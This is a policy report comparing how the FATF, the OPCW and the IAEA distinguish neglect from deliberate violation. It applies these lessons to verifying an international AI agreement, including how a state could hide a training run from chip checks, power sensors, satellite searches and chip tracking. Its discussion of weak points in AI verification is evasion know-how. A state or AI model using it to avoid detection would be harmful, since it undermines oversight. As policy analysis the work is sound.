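Iran made its commitment in June 2016, and its plan expired in January 2018. The FATF asked for closer supervision of Iranian banks' foreign branches in October 2019 and for full countermeasures in February 2020, more than three and a half years after the commitment. Iran's law on terrorist financing exempts groups "attempting to end foreign occupation, colonialism and racism". This exemption is better evidence of Iran's motives than the missed deadlines are, because deleting it takes a decision by lawmakers and hardly any administrative capacity.

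Iran has since made small changes. In January 2026 it told the FATF that it had ratified two UN conventions, but the FATF thought its reservations too broad. In September it reported a procedure for receiving foreign requests to freeze assets. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, notes in *International cooperation* (2026) that the FATF considered this limited progress and asked Iran to change the underlying law. Iran may be holding back so that it can keep evading American sanctions. In the Guyana Inquirer's news report *Iran seeks to get out of FATF blacklist amid domestic political divisions*, hardliners suggest that disclosing information to the FATF would make evasion harder. The report is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the pattern of Iran's reforms. Deliberate defection is a better explanation for Iran than for Myanmar, even though Iranian politicians disagree about whether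 to comply.

North Korea has no agreed plan to be measured against, so the FATF cites its continued failure to repair its financial controls and the threat from its weapons financing. Since 2011 the FATF has asked other countries to close North Korean bank branches and end correspondent relationships, the arrangements through which banks move money across borders for one another. North Korea has nevertheless increased its connections with the international financial system, often through front companies. The countermeasures are meant to protect other countries' banks, which would need protection even if North Korea's failures were not deliberate.

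### Four countries past their deadlines

In June 2026, four grey-listed countries had missed every deadline in their plans, but the FATF responded to them differently. The table is based on FATF's *grey list* (2026).

| Country | Committed | Progress | FATF's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiti | June 2021 | Continued | Praised its commitment amid a difficult security situation and encouraged it to continue |
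| South Sudan | June 2021 | Limited | Encouraged it again and asked for stronger political commitment |
| Cameroon | June 2023 | Continued | Encouraged it to finish as soon as possible |
| Vietnam | June 2023 | Some steps | Strongly urged it to act swiftly |

In October the FATF singled out Vietnam. The Star's *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes* (2026) describes this as putting the country on notice for dragging its feet. According to FIN-FSA, the FATF will consider its next steps if Vietnam does not tangibly improve by the next meeting. Vietnam's deadlines had expired 17 months before the October decision, whereas the FATF put Myanmar on the black list 13 months after its deadlines expired.

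South Sudan had also made limited progress, yet the FATF addressed it more gently than it did Vietnam. One explanation is that the FATF informally allows for incapacity. Its rules permit this, since they state that it *may* find progress insufficient, and it openly mentioned Haiti's circumstances. Another is that Vietnam has a much larger financial system, so its weaknesses could do more harm abroad. The public statements do not show which consideration mattered more.

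The FATF decided in June 2014 that Syria and Yemen had completed their plans, but the security situation has prevented the visit needed to confirm that the reforms are working. Both were therefore still on the list 12 years later.

The time a country spends on the list is a poor guide to its capacity. On 30 October 2026 the FATF removed Côte d'Ivoire 24 months after it had committed to its plan, Monaco after 28 months, Bulgaria after 36 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo after 48. Congo's slow exit fits the idea that weak states need longer, but Côte d'Ivoire took four months less than Monaco, one of the richest places in the world, and a year less than Bulgaria, an EU member. The comparison is rough because their plans differed, but a compliance body that treated slowness as a sign of incapacity would have misjudged several of these countries.

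### Which states does the FATF now spare?

These removals left 18 countries and territories on the grey list: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands and Yemen. The black list did not change. Iran and North Korea still faced countermeasures, and Myanmar still faced enhanced checks.

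The list should contain fewer very poor states in future. In October 2024 FATF (2024) announced new selection criteria for the current round of evaluations. A country with bad marks now gets priority for active review only if it meets one of three conditions:

- It is a member of the FATF.
- It is a high-income country with more than two banks.
- It has more than $10 billion in broad money, which is roughly its cash and bank deposits.

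Other countries with bad marks go into a pool, from which the FATF can still call them for review. The FATF expected the new criteria to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in this round.

States that the UN classes as least developed countries get further protection. According to the announcement, the FATF will not give them priority, even above $10 billion, unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk. Under the procedures, however, those above $10 billion escape active review only if the review group reaches consensus that they do not pose a significant risk, so a single delegation can keep them under review by objecting. Least developed countries under active review normally get two years of observation instead of one.

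This approach makes allowance for incapacity by category, before anyone alleges a failure. It is crude, because a least developed country may have a government that protects launderers, while a slightly richer one may have hardly any trained investigators. But the UN's classification does not depend on what a government tells the FATF, so a government would find it hard to get into the category by pretending to lack capacity. An AI agreement could use a similar rule to decide which host states get longer to set up their controls.

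### What does a listing cost?

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but banks and investors can react on their own. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this unofficial market enforcement in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). Morse argues that banks treat a listing as a sign of risk and make business with the country slower or more expensive, so governments change their laws to recover access to finance. In Morse's comparisons, listed states adopted laws against terrorist financing sooner than unlisted ones. This supports the idea that listing changes legislation, but it is weaker evidence on whether anyone applies the new laws.

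*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimates that gray-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. It uses machine learning to help separate the effect of listing from other influences on investment. The estimate depends on how well this works, because countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that deter investors.

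A later study from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, found a smaller effect using two methods. One also used machine learning to adjust for differences between countries, and estimated that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. The other compared flows just before and after the FATF published its decisions, when little else about a country should have changed, and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. Effects on money leaving the country were smaller and less robust. These estimates may miss part of the damage because, according to the study, firms can adjust while the evaluation is still under way.

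Robert Kudrle's *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (2009) examined the blacklists that the FATF and other bodies published around 2000 and found no substantial, consistent effect on banking in the places they named. A listing probably costs most countries some foreign money, though less than the IMF figure, and the amount varies a good deal.

Even the smaller estimates are large compared with the cost of repairs. Suppose State A has a GDP of $20 billion a year, or $5 billion a quarter. A fall of 1.3–2.6% of GDP would mean $65–130 million less investment each quarter, while policing its data centre properly costs $5 million a year. The threat would give its ministers a strong reason to find the $5 million, even though lost investment is not the same as lost government revenue. Iran and North Korea were already under heavy sanctions, so they had much less to lose from the black list.

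### Do the right states pay?

Critics object that poor states bear most of the burden. They have the fewest investigators and depend heavily on foreign banks for trade and for money that workers send home. The FATF replies that dirty money hurts these countries most, that the plan shows them where to spend limited resources, and that the new criteria will spare many of them. However, the criteria have not removed Haiti or South Sudan from the list, and advice about priorities does not fund more investigators.

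Another complaint is that powerful countries escape the grey list. None of the 18 places on it is a member of the FATF. When members revised the procedures, they rejected a lower threshold for closer review that might have put some major economies on the list. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, wanted the 2024 reform to go further. RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) records his view that international financial centres that help illicit money flow should face higher standards.

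Membership does not fully protect a state from being listed. South Africa and Türkiye were both members when the FATF listed them, and the new criteria give priority to members with bad marks, whatever their size. But a public statement needs consensus, and a powerful state has more allies among the members than Haiti does. If an AI agreement copied this rule, State B or a close ally might be able to block its own listing.

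Governments can also pass laws that they do not apply. The FATF counters this mainly by marking results separately, visiting countries and demanding evidence such as a rise in prosecutions. These measures make it harder to comply only on paper, although a ministry can raise the number of prosecutions by pursuing small offenders. Pressure may also encourage governments to enforce the wrong things. The FATF has asked Venezuela to reconsider parts of a law on non-profit organisations that it adopted in November 2024, because oversight should target real risks and leave legitimate groups alone.

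### Could a similar list work for data centres?

State A would fit this system fairly well. Evaluators could assess its know-your-customer law and separately test whether the company that runs its data centre can identify its customers. After a year or two of help, a public listing might lead chip sellers and cloud customers to scrutinise State A more closely, and the minister would have a reason to fix the remaining problems.

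For State B, the normal route would be even slower than Kyoto's, with a year of observation and about another year before the FATF judged its progress. The FATF can skip the observation period if any delegation with direct and specific knowledge of a serious threat nominates the country for active review and the members agree. Even then, the country first gets a chance to commit to a plan. State B could sign the plan, meet the early deadlines and finish training the model while on the grey list.

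## How did chemical and nuclear inspectors tell neglect from deception?

Dozens of states have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention by not passing the laws it requires. Syria broke it by hiding part of its arsenal and attacking its own towns with sarin, a nerve agent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, sent legal advisers to the states without the required laws and eventually suspended Syria's right to vote. Syria's deception was harder to tell from neglect at first, because the gaps in its weapons declaration might also have been left by a disorganised government fighting a civil war.

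### Missing laws

Article VII of the convention requires each member to adopt the laws it needs to comply with the treaty, especially criminal penalties, and to inform the OPCW of them, as VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains. Each member must also name a national authority to deal with the OPCW. In 2003 only about a third of members had laws covering every key area. That October, members agreed on an action plan with a deadline of November 2005, which many missed.

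The OPCW now tracks a set of basic measures, such as penalties for violations and controls on trade in dangerous chemicals. The table combines figures from OPCW (2021) with the status on 31 July 2025 from OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

| | 2021 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laws cover all the basic measures | 118 states | 130 states |
| Laws cover some of them | 40 | 36 |
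| No law reported | 35 | 27 |

That is three more states a year with full legislation. At this rate the remaining 63 would need another 21 years.

The OPCW helps members that lack the required legislation by reviewing draft laws, holding workshops and pairing experienced national authorities with weaker ones. It also ran a visit for four influential decision-makers from one country and advised them on how to argue for a bill at home. This kind of help targets a government's priorities more than its skills. Newsday reported that Syria's suspension in 2021 was the first sanction of its kind, so no member seems to have lost its rights over missing legislation.

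In 2025 the OPCW asked every member for an update. Only nine of the 27 states with no reported law replied, compared with 127 of the other 166. Failure to reply is therefore typical of states with weak administrations, and poor evidence that a government is hiding weapons. Some states that replied reported fewer measures than in earlier years, which the OPCW partly attributes to poor record-keeping. Others mentioned staff shortages and turnover. So inconsistent reports are also common among states that nobody suspects of a violation.

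The OPCW offers help without first establishing why a parliament has not passed the required law. This is sensible, because helping a state that is stalling on purpose wastes only some advisers' time. But it also means that a government that doesn't want to police its chemical companies can appear merely slow for years.

### Syria's changing declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013 to avert threatened US air strikes, weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The chemicals declared for removal left the country in 2014, and inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 facilities, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The government moved the chemicals to the coast during a war,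 which shows that it could organise difficult work when it wanted to.

An OPCW team began checking Syria's declaration in 2014 against samples, site visits and interviews, and Syria kept having to revise it. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) counted 17 amendments by September 2021 and attributed them to investigators' discoveries. There were 20 by October 2024. The OPCW raised 26 issues and resolved only seven.

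Several chemical findings contradicted Syria's account. Early samples from a military research site contained traces of the nerve agents sarin and VX, which Syria had not declared there. Samples from 2020 showed an undiluted chemical warfare agent in a large container at a declared facility, and Syria's account did not explain its presence. The OPCW also concluded that Syria had made nerve agents or loaded them into weapons at a plant it had declared as never used.

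Assad's officials blamed the war and lost records for gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration. Both excuses could have been true, because fighting did make many sites dangerous and armies do burn files. But chemical residues can last for years on equipment, so inspectors could test parts of the declaration without records.

Inspectors could easily check one claim of wartime damage because they had seen the missing evidence elsewhere. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit al-Nasiriyah 1, a former production site, the month before. It said the strike had destroyed two gas cylinders, which were evidence in the investigation of a 2018 chlorine attack on the town of Douma. But inspectors had last seen the cylinders at a different site about 60 kilometres away, and had told Syria not to move them without permission. Al-Bab reported that Syria did not answer three letters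 about the damage. The missiles may well have hit the site, but that does not explain why the cylinders were there.

Syria also refused a visa to the OPCW team's leading technical expert in 2021, which brought the team's consultations in Damascus to a halt.

### Sarin after the stockpile had gone

In 2018, the OPCW's members gave it the power to name attackers. In April 2020, its investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria and its ally Russia repeatedly denied that the government had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

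Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the OPCW's Executive Council inferred from the attacks that Syria had not declared its whole programme. The sarin used in 2017 must have come from a hidden stock or from new production, because the declared stock had left the country three years earlier. Either would have required decisions by people with authority over the air force's bombs. The chlorine attack is weaker evidence that the declaration was incomplete, because waterworks everywhere use chlorine, but dropping it on a hospital is plainly a violation.

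In July 2020 the council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the remaining issues with its original declaration. Syria did none of these. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights, according to the Oman Observer. Russia, China and Iran voted against.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use, but the penalty was also mild. Syria lost its vote and could not stand for the council or hold office in the OPCW, but it remained a member with all its obligations. The penalty had no visible effect, as Assad's government still had not completed any of the three measures when it fell in December 2024, more than three and a half years after the penalty.

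The investigators had issued five reports by January 2026. The latest, OPCW (2026), concerns an attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. According to Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, the investigators attributed six attacks to Assad's forces and one to the militant group Islamic State across the five reports. The finding against Islamic State makes it harder to dismiss them as working against the government.

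### What the next government let inspectors see

Compliance bodies rarely learn whether they diagnosed a violation correctly. They could find out in Syria because a new government inherited the treaty obligations and opened the sites. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents by June 2026.

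In May 2026, inspectors and Syrian officials found more than 70 rockets and bombs at undeclared sites, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. They also found hexamine, an additive that investigators had treated as a signature of the government's sarin. Some of the bombs were the type that struck Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to the United Nations (2026). Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) adds that some rockets were the type that struck Ghouta.

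Abdulghany calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. In its May report, the OPCW said only that the declaration still could not be considered accurate and complete. But fraud is the better explanation, because several hidden stores of munitions are hard to explain as bad bookkeeping, especially when the air force had used the same types. The new government gains from blaming the old one, since it wants foreign governments to lift sanctions and pay for reconstruction. However, the evidence does not depend on the government's word, because the OPCW's own inspectors took part in the search.

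The documents are also relevant to the claim that records were lost. In January 2026 the authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes, and in March three more with over 7,500 pages, so a good deal of the programme's paperwork had evidently survived the war. The OPCW was still analysing the documents in May, and it was not yet clear whether they included the papers that inspectors had requested from Assad's officials.

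The new government's problems look much more like incapacity. The shortages listed in an OPCW assessment include protective equipment, trained staff and the means to store and transport chemicals safely. Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, which may have destroyed evidence. After the American and Israeli war against Iran began in February 2026, the OPCW had to pull its team out of Syria for several weeks.

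Evidence has gone missing under the new government as well. When inspectors visited sites near Aleppo in January 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a place that someone had reported to the OPCW. This looks similar to the loss of two cylinders in 2021, though on a larger scale. But this time the army opened an investigation, and the government sent the OPCW its preliminary findings. The investigation may still prove inadequate, but the two cases show that a government's response to a loss is more informative than the loss itself.

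### Why Syria got its vote back

On 15 June 2026 Syria amended the declaration again, adding facilities, munitions and storage sites. On 9 July the Executive Council restored its rights by consensus. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" and the new authorities' concrete steps to cooperate.

The OPCW's members restored Syria's rights largely because its government had become willing to comply, though 19 of the 26 issues were still open at the end of June. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete all three measures first, so in November 2025 the members created an exception that let the council take progress into account. Kyoto's enforcement branch did the opposite with Lithuania, whose willingness to fix its reporting made no difference until it had finished doing so.

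In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs found in May, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW verification since 2014. In early November they identified what they believe to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report for Syria's state news agency. Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been part of the programme. Abdulghany puts the additional cost for 2027 at about €12.3 million. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible.

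### Which signs revealed a choice?

Most of the signs seen under Assad have also appeared under his successors, so Syria is a useful check on how much each sign reveals about motive.

Missing records are the weakest sign of deception, because many ordinary members cannot keep track of their own laws. Amendments alone are only slightly stronger evidence, since a government that is still learning about its own programme has to correct its declaration. Their timing is more informative. Assad's amendments tended to follow discoveries that inspectors had made despite his resistance. The June 2026 amendment also followed a discovery, but one that the government had helped inspectors make.

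Undeclared agents in samples are strong evidence that a declaration is wrong, but much weaker evidence of why. Since 2025, inspectors in Syria have found chemical warfare agents in samples from buried barrels, and nobody takes this as proof that the new government is cheating. Under Assad, samples became incriminating because the officials who had run the programme could not explain them consistently.

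Refusing access is stronger evidence of deception if granting it would have been easy. Fighting can close a road to inspectors for months, but it does not stop a foreign ministry from issuing them visas. The exemption in Iran's terrorist financing law was informative for the same reason. The equivalent at a data centre might be a government refusing to hand over power logs it already has.

Syria's use of sarin was the strongest evidence by far. A weak state might lose track of an old bomb, but loading one onto an aircraft is a deliberate act. The evidence also came from separate investigations of attacks, so it did not depend on the same missing files as the other signs. But it was available only after people had died, and a verification regime that waits for comparable evidence will often act too late. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights seven years after it began to find gaps in the declaration.

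### South Korea's experiments

Nuclear inspectors have had to judge violations in which no one used a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states declare their nuclear material and do not divert it to weapons. If its board of 35 governments finds a state in non-compliance, the agency's statute requires the board to report this to the UN Security Council.

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state-funded institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had made only about 0.2 grams, some of it enriched to 77%, which is close to weapons grade. South Korea soon admitted that other scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982. The IAEA assumes that a bomb needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium, more than ten thousand times as much.

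The government blamed scientists who it said had acted without its knowledge. State B might say the same about its rogue contractor, but the excuse is more believable for a laboratory experiment than for 20,000 chips. South Korea's disclosure was also not entirely spontaneous, because it had just accepted stricter inspection rules that would have required it to declare more of its research. Before those rules took effect, it had refused requests to visit the laser laboratory. Samples from the 1990s had also shown traces of plutonium at the site of the older experiment.

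In November 2004 the board shared the director general's "serious concern". It also noted that the quantities were small, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating. It did not find South Korea in non-compliance, so it sent no report to the Security Council.

### Iran's two findings

An Iranian exile group revealed a large enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors gradually learned that Iran had hidden enrichment work for 18 years. Iran had also imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium in 1991 without declaring it. In 2003 it delayed sampling for months at a workshop called Kalaye Electric, and when inspectors finally got in, they found that the workshop had been substantially rebuilt. Samples still contained enriched uranium. Iran had denied using nuclear material there, but it then admitted that it had tested centrifuges, the machines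 that enrich uranium, with uranium gas.

Iran claimed that the most highly enriched particles in those samples had come into the country on second-hand centrifuge parts, and in 2005 the IAEA found that the evidence, on balance, supported this for most of them. Iran had lied about the workshop, but an inspector who treated the particles as proof of secret bomb-making would have been wrong.

The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council the following February. It made a second finding on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Inspectors had detected man-made uranium particles at undeclared places, and since 2019 Iran had not given them a credible explanation. The second finding concerned what Iran had left out of its declarations, not its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, which by then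 exceeded 400 kilograms but had been declared.

| | South Korea, 2004 | Iran, 2005 | Iran, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | Under a gram of enriched uranium and plutonium | Tonnes of imported uranium, centrifuge tests | Traces from an old programme |
| Disclosure | Came forward as stricter rules took effect | After exiles exposed Natanz | Explanations that the evidence contradicted |
| Access | Refused at first, then granted | Delayed at a rebuilt workshop | Refused for months at two sites in 2020 |
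| Pattern | A few experiments over two decades | 18 years of concealment | About six years without credible answers |
| Board's conclusion | Serious concern | Non-compliance | Non-compliance |

The scale of the violations does not fully explain the three outcomes, because the second finding against Iran, in 2025, was based on traces of nuclear material. Whether each state disclosed its activities, and the pattern of its answers to inspectors, fit the outcomes better. A formal finding may also achieve little by itself. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the 2025 finding, and within weeks Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

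### Did alliances decide the outcome?

Iran has long complained of a double standard, and South Korea is a close ally of the United States. The complaint has some merit, because in 1992 the board reported Romania to the Security Council over an experiment that separated about 0.1 grams of plutonium, less than South Korea had separated, even though a new Romanian government had invited the inspectors. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department in 2004, later argued that the board should have found South Korea in non-compliance too.

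The timing of the first Iranian finding also looks political. The board knew of most of the breaches by late 2003, but delayed the finding while Iran negotiated with Britain, France and Germany and suspended parts of its programme. It made the finding in 2005, after Iran had resumed converting uranium. Votes on Syria at the OPCW also followed alliances, and Russia defended the government it was helping to keep in power.

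Alliances do not change what inspectors find in a sample, however, and Iran concealed far more than South Korea did, for far longer. A neutral board would probably also have put more pressure on Iran. Politics seems a better explanation for why South Korea escaped a formal finding of non-compliance. The board could have made that finding and reported it to the Security Council for information only, as it did with Romania and, in 2004, with Libya, which had just given up a secret weapons programme. South Korea would then have faced the same legal test as Iran without the same pressure.

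## What evidence would point to a hidden training run?

Inspectors caught Iran and Syria partly through traces of uranium and nerve agents, but a training run leaves no such residue. To find State B's two-month run on 20,000 undeclared chips, inspectors would have to rely on computer records, electricity use, chip sales, satellite images and whatever the people involved were willing to say.

### Declared and undeclared computing

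Inspectors would want to check the uses of compute that State B declared and find out whether it left out any large ones. Baker and colleagues distinguish false declarations from accurate declarations of prohibited uses. The difference can help inspectors judge motive. A government that reports a training run as a weather simulation has lied, whereas one that openly reports a run above the limit may have misunderstood the rule or may be hoping that nobody reads the declaration.

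A government that cheats can choose how, so the chance of catching it depends on the weakest check. Suppose inspectors would detect 95% of false declarations and 90% of undeclared runs in known data centres, but only 30% of hidden facilities. A cheating government would then build a hidden facility and face a 30% chance of discovery. More sensors in its declared data centres would not change that, but a whistleblower programme that independently exposed 40% of hidden facilities would raise the chance to 58%.

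### What could each layer reveal?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers, which are largely independent ways of checking declarations. They assess whether each layer would detect a violation, but not whether it would explain one, so the table's column on intent is an inference from how the layers work.

| Layer | Evidence of a violation | Evidence of intent | Ready? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
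| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Tampering with the chips | No |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | Tampering with the taps | No |
| Power and other sensors | More computing than the declared work needs | Tampering with the sensors | No |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know and choose to report | Who gave the order, and what they knew | Mostly |
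| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | The reasons people give, and whether someone coached them | Mostly |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases, messages | Orders and discussions among officials | Yes, in states with capable agencies |

Chip features could provide the most detailed evidence. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then sign a record of the code and data behind each model. Designers could also make chips that block prohibited work, even in a building that inspectors had never found. But researchers have repeatedly broken the security of commercial chips. A graduate student with a laptop defeated one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and a government could put in far more effort. If the flaws were in the hardware, software updates might not fix them, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

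Both sides can examine a network tap before anyone installs it, which is easier than examining the chips themselves. But taps that captured all traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign networking hardware whose details they keep secret.

Sensors are simpler, but their readings are harder to interpret. A power meter shows that chips are busy, but not how much useful work they do. A chip may achieve from less than 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the task and the programmers' skill.

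An honest operator can therefore fail the check. Suppose an operator spends 29 days running many small, permitted jobs on 2,000 H100s, for a total of 10^24 operations. Its programmers are inexperienced and reach only 20% of the chips' theoretical speed. Inspectors assume 50%, which good teams commonly reach in training. They calculate that the declared work should have taken about 560,000 chip-hours, but the sensors recorded 1.39 million. The unexplained 830,000 chip-hours would be enough for a run of 1.5 × 10^24 operations, the same size as the prohibited run in State A. Baker and colleagues suggest using realistic estimates of efficiency and sending engineers to help operators reach them.

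Technical layers provide evidence about intent mainly when someone has interfered with them. A careless electrician could break the seal on a meter, but a secret change to a chip design could hardly be an accident. A specialist in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing a design normally takes several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

Large AI projects involve many people who could become whistleblowers or give interviews. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Builders, chip suppliers, maintenance workers and procurement officers might also know something about a hidden facility. An engineer may know only that a job was unusually large. Officials who discussed or ordered the run know why it happened, so their testimony is the most valuable evidence about intent.

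Staff may be afraid to talk if their government is watching them. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that relevant staff regularly visit an office that inspectors control, so that a visit does not single anyone out. Paying whistleblowers might encourage false accusations, but inspectors could limit these by paying only for claims they can confirm. A small and loyal team could still keep a training run secret, and the number of people who know about it may fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

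National intelligence agencies can collect evidence without State B's permission, and nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from such agencies. An intercepted order from a minister would be stronger evidence of intent than any sensor reading, but the agency that intercepted it might refuse to explain how. Other members of the agreement would then have to trust a government that may be State B's rival.

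Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that the great majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but point out that physical access can often substitute for advanced technology. Inspectors could already count the chips in a data centre and install cameras, provided they know where it is and the government lets them in.

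Baker and colleagues also propose a way to work out who is to blame for a violation. A cloud provider or host government should usually notice a violation before foreign inspectors do, so suspicion falls on the user if the provider or government reports it, and on the provider or government if it doesn't. This test is fair to State B, which has a well-staffed regulator, but it would wrongly incriminate State A, whose four officials didn't report the violation because they hadn't noticed it.

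### How small a data centre can inspectors find?

According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the search for hidden facilities is the first part of verification to fail as violations require less compute. Satellites can pick out a large AI data centre by the equipment around it. The research group Epoch AI maps such sites from public sources, and its *Methodology* lists cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation as the features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or a factory.

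A facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 megawatts (MW) and usually needs a cooling plant that looks too big for the building. One with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment for facilities that nobody is trying to hide. The last two columns again assume that the chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed.

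| H100-equivalents | Power | Can outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time for State B's run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 7 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | 3 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much less often | 1 month | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Hardly ever | Nearly 10 months | 32 years |

A training run as large as State B's needs either a facility big enough that satellites have a fair chance of spotting it, or several years at a smaller one. But a state could still exceed a limit of 10^24 operations with a facility a tenth the size of those outsiders can usually find. A low limit on training is therefore much harder to verify than a high one.

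A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they can combine images with other sources.

Active concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. State B's 20,000 chips fall within that range, so a satellite search that found nothing would be only weak evidence that its government had complied.

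Electricity records can narrow the search, but they produce many false leads. State B's facility would draw about 20 MW day and night, but a paper mill, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine might do the same. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. An unexplained load of 20 MW is a reason to visit a building, but it is weak evidence of a training run.

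Public mapping of AI data centres has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that in late 2025 the group tracked 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts coverage at 44% in September 2026. By 3 December, Epoch AI estimated 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%, so the sites missing from the map could hold anywhere from 21% to 70% of the world's AI compute.

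Most of the progress concerns sites much larger than State B's. The biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or 74 times as many as State B hid. In November 2026 the group also analysed a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, so outsiders can evidently study a site of that size in China. But Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 MW, and State B's would be a fifth of that size.

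Analysts can misjudge a data centre even after they have found it. Epoch AI expects its estimates of a site's electrical power for computing to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. If State B declared a site at 100 MW and analysts estimated 140 MW, the difference would be within that margin, even though the extra 40 MW could run twice as many chips as State B hid.

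### Where are the chips?

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because a training run can be split across several smaller sites. Chip production is also easier to watch because few companies are involved. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would only have to search for chips made earlier.

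Tracking would also make missing chips better evidence of motive. If State B's 20,000 chips were older than the agreement, a clerk might have left them off a list by mistake. If the factory had made them after tracking began, someone must have removed them from a monitored supply chain or falsified the records.

Today's chip ownership records are too incomplete for that. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular owner. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixed group of other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for, enough to fill 50 facilities the size of State B's.

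Most of the untraced chips probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* mentions smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, firms that buy their own hardware, and scientific laboratories. Knowing the owner may not reveal who is using the chips or where they are, because a cloud company may rent its chips to anyone and may keep them in another country.

Some gaps are mistakes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the group found it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "other" category, an error that inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. An inspector who treated the excess as hidden chips would have searched for 50 secret facilities that did not exist.

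The totals are also growing fast. Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes for Google reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so the total of 20.2 million is already out of date. If the percentage of chips that investigators cannot trace stays the same, the number of untraced chips will keep rising.

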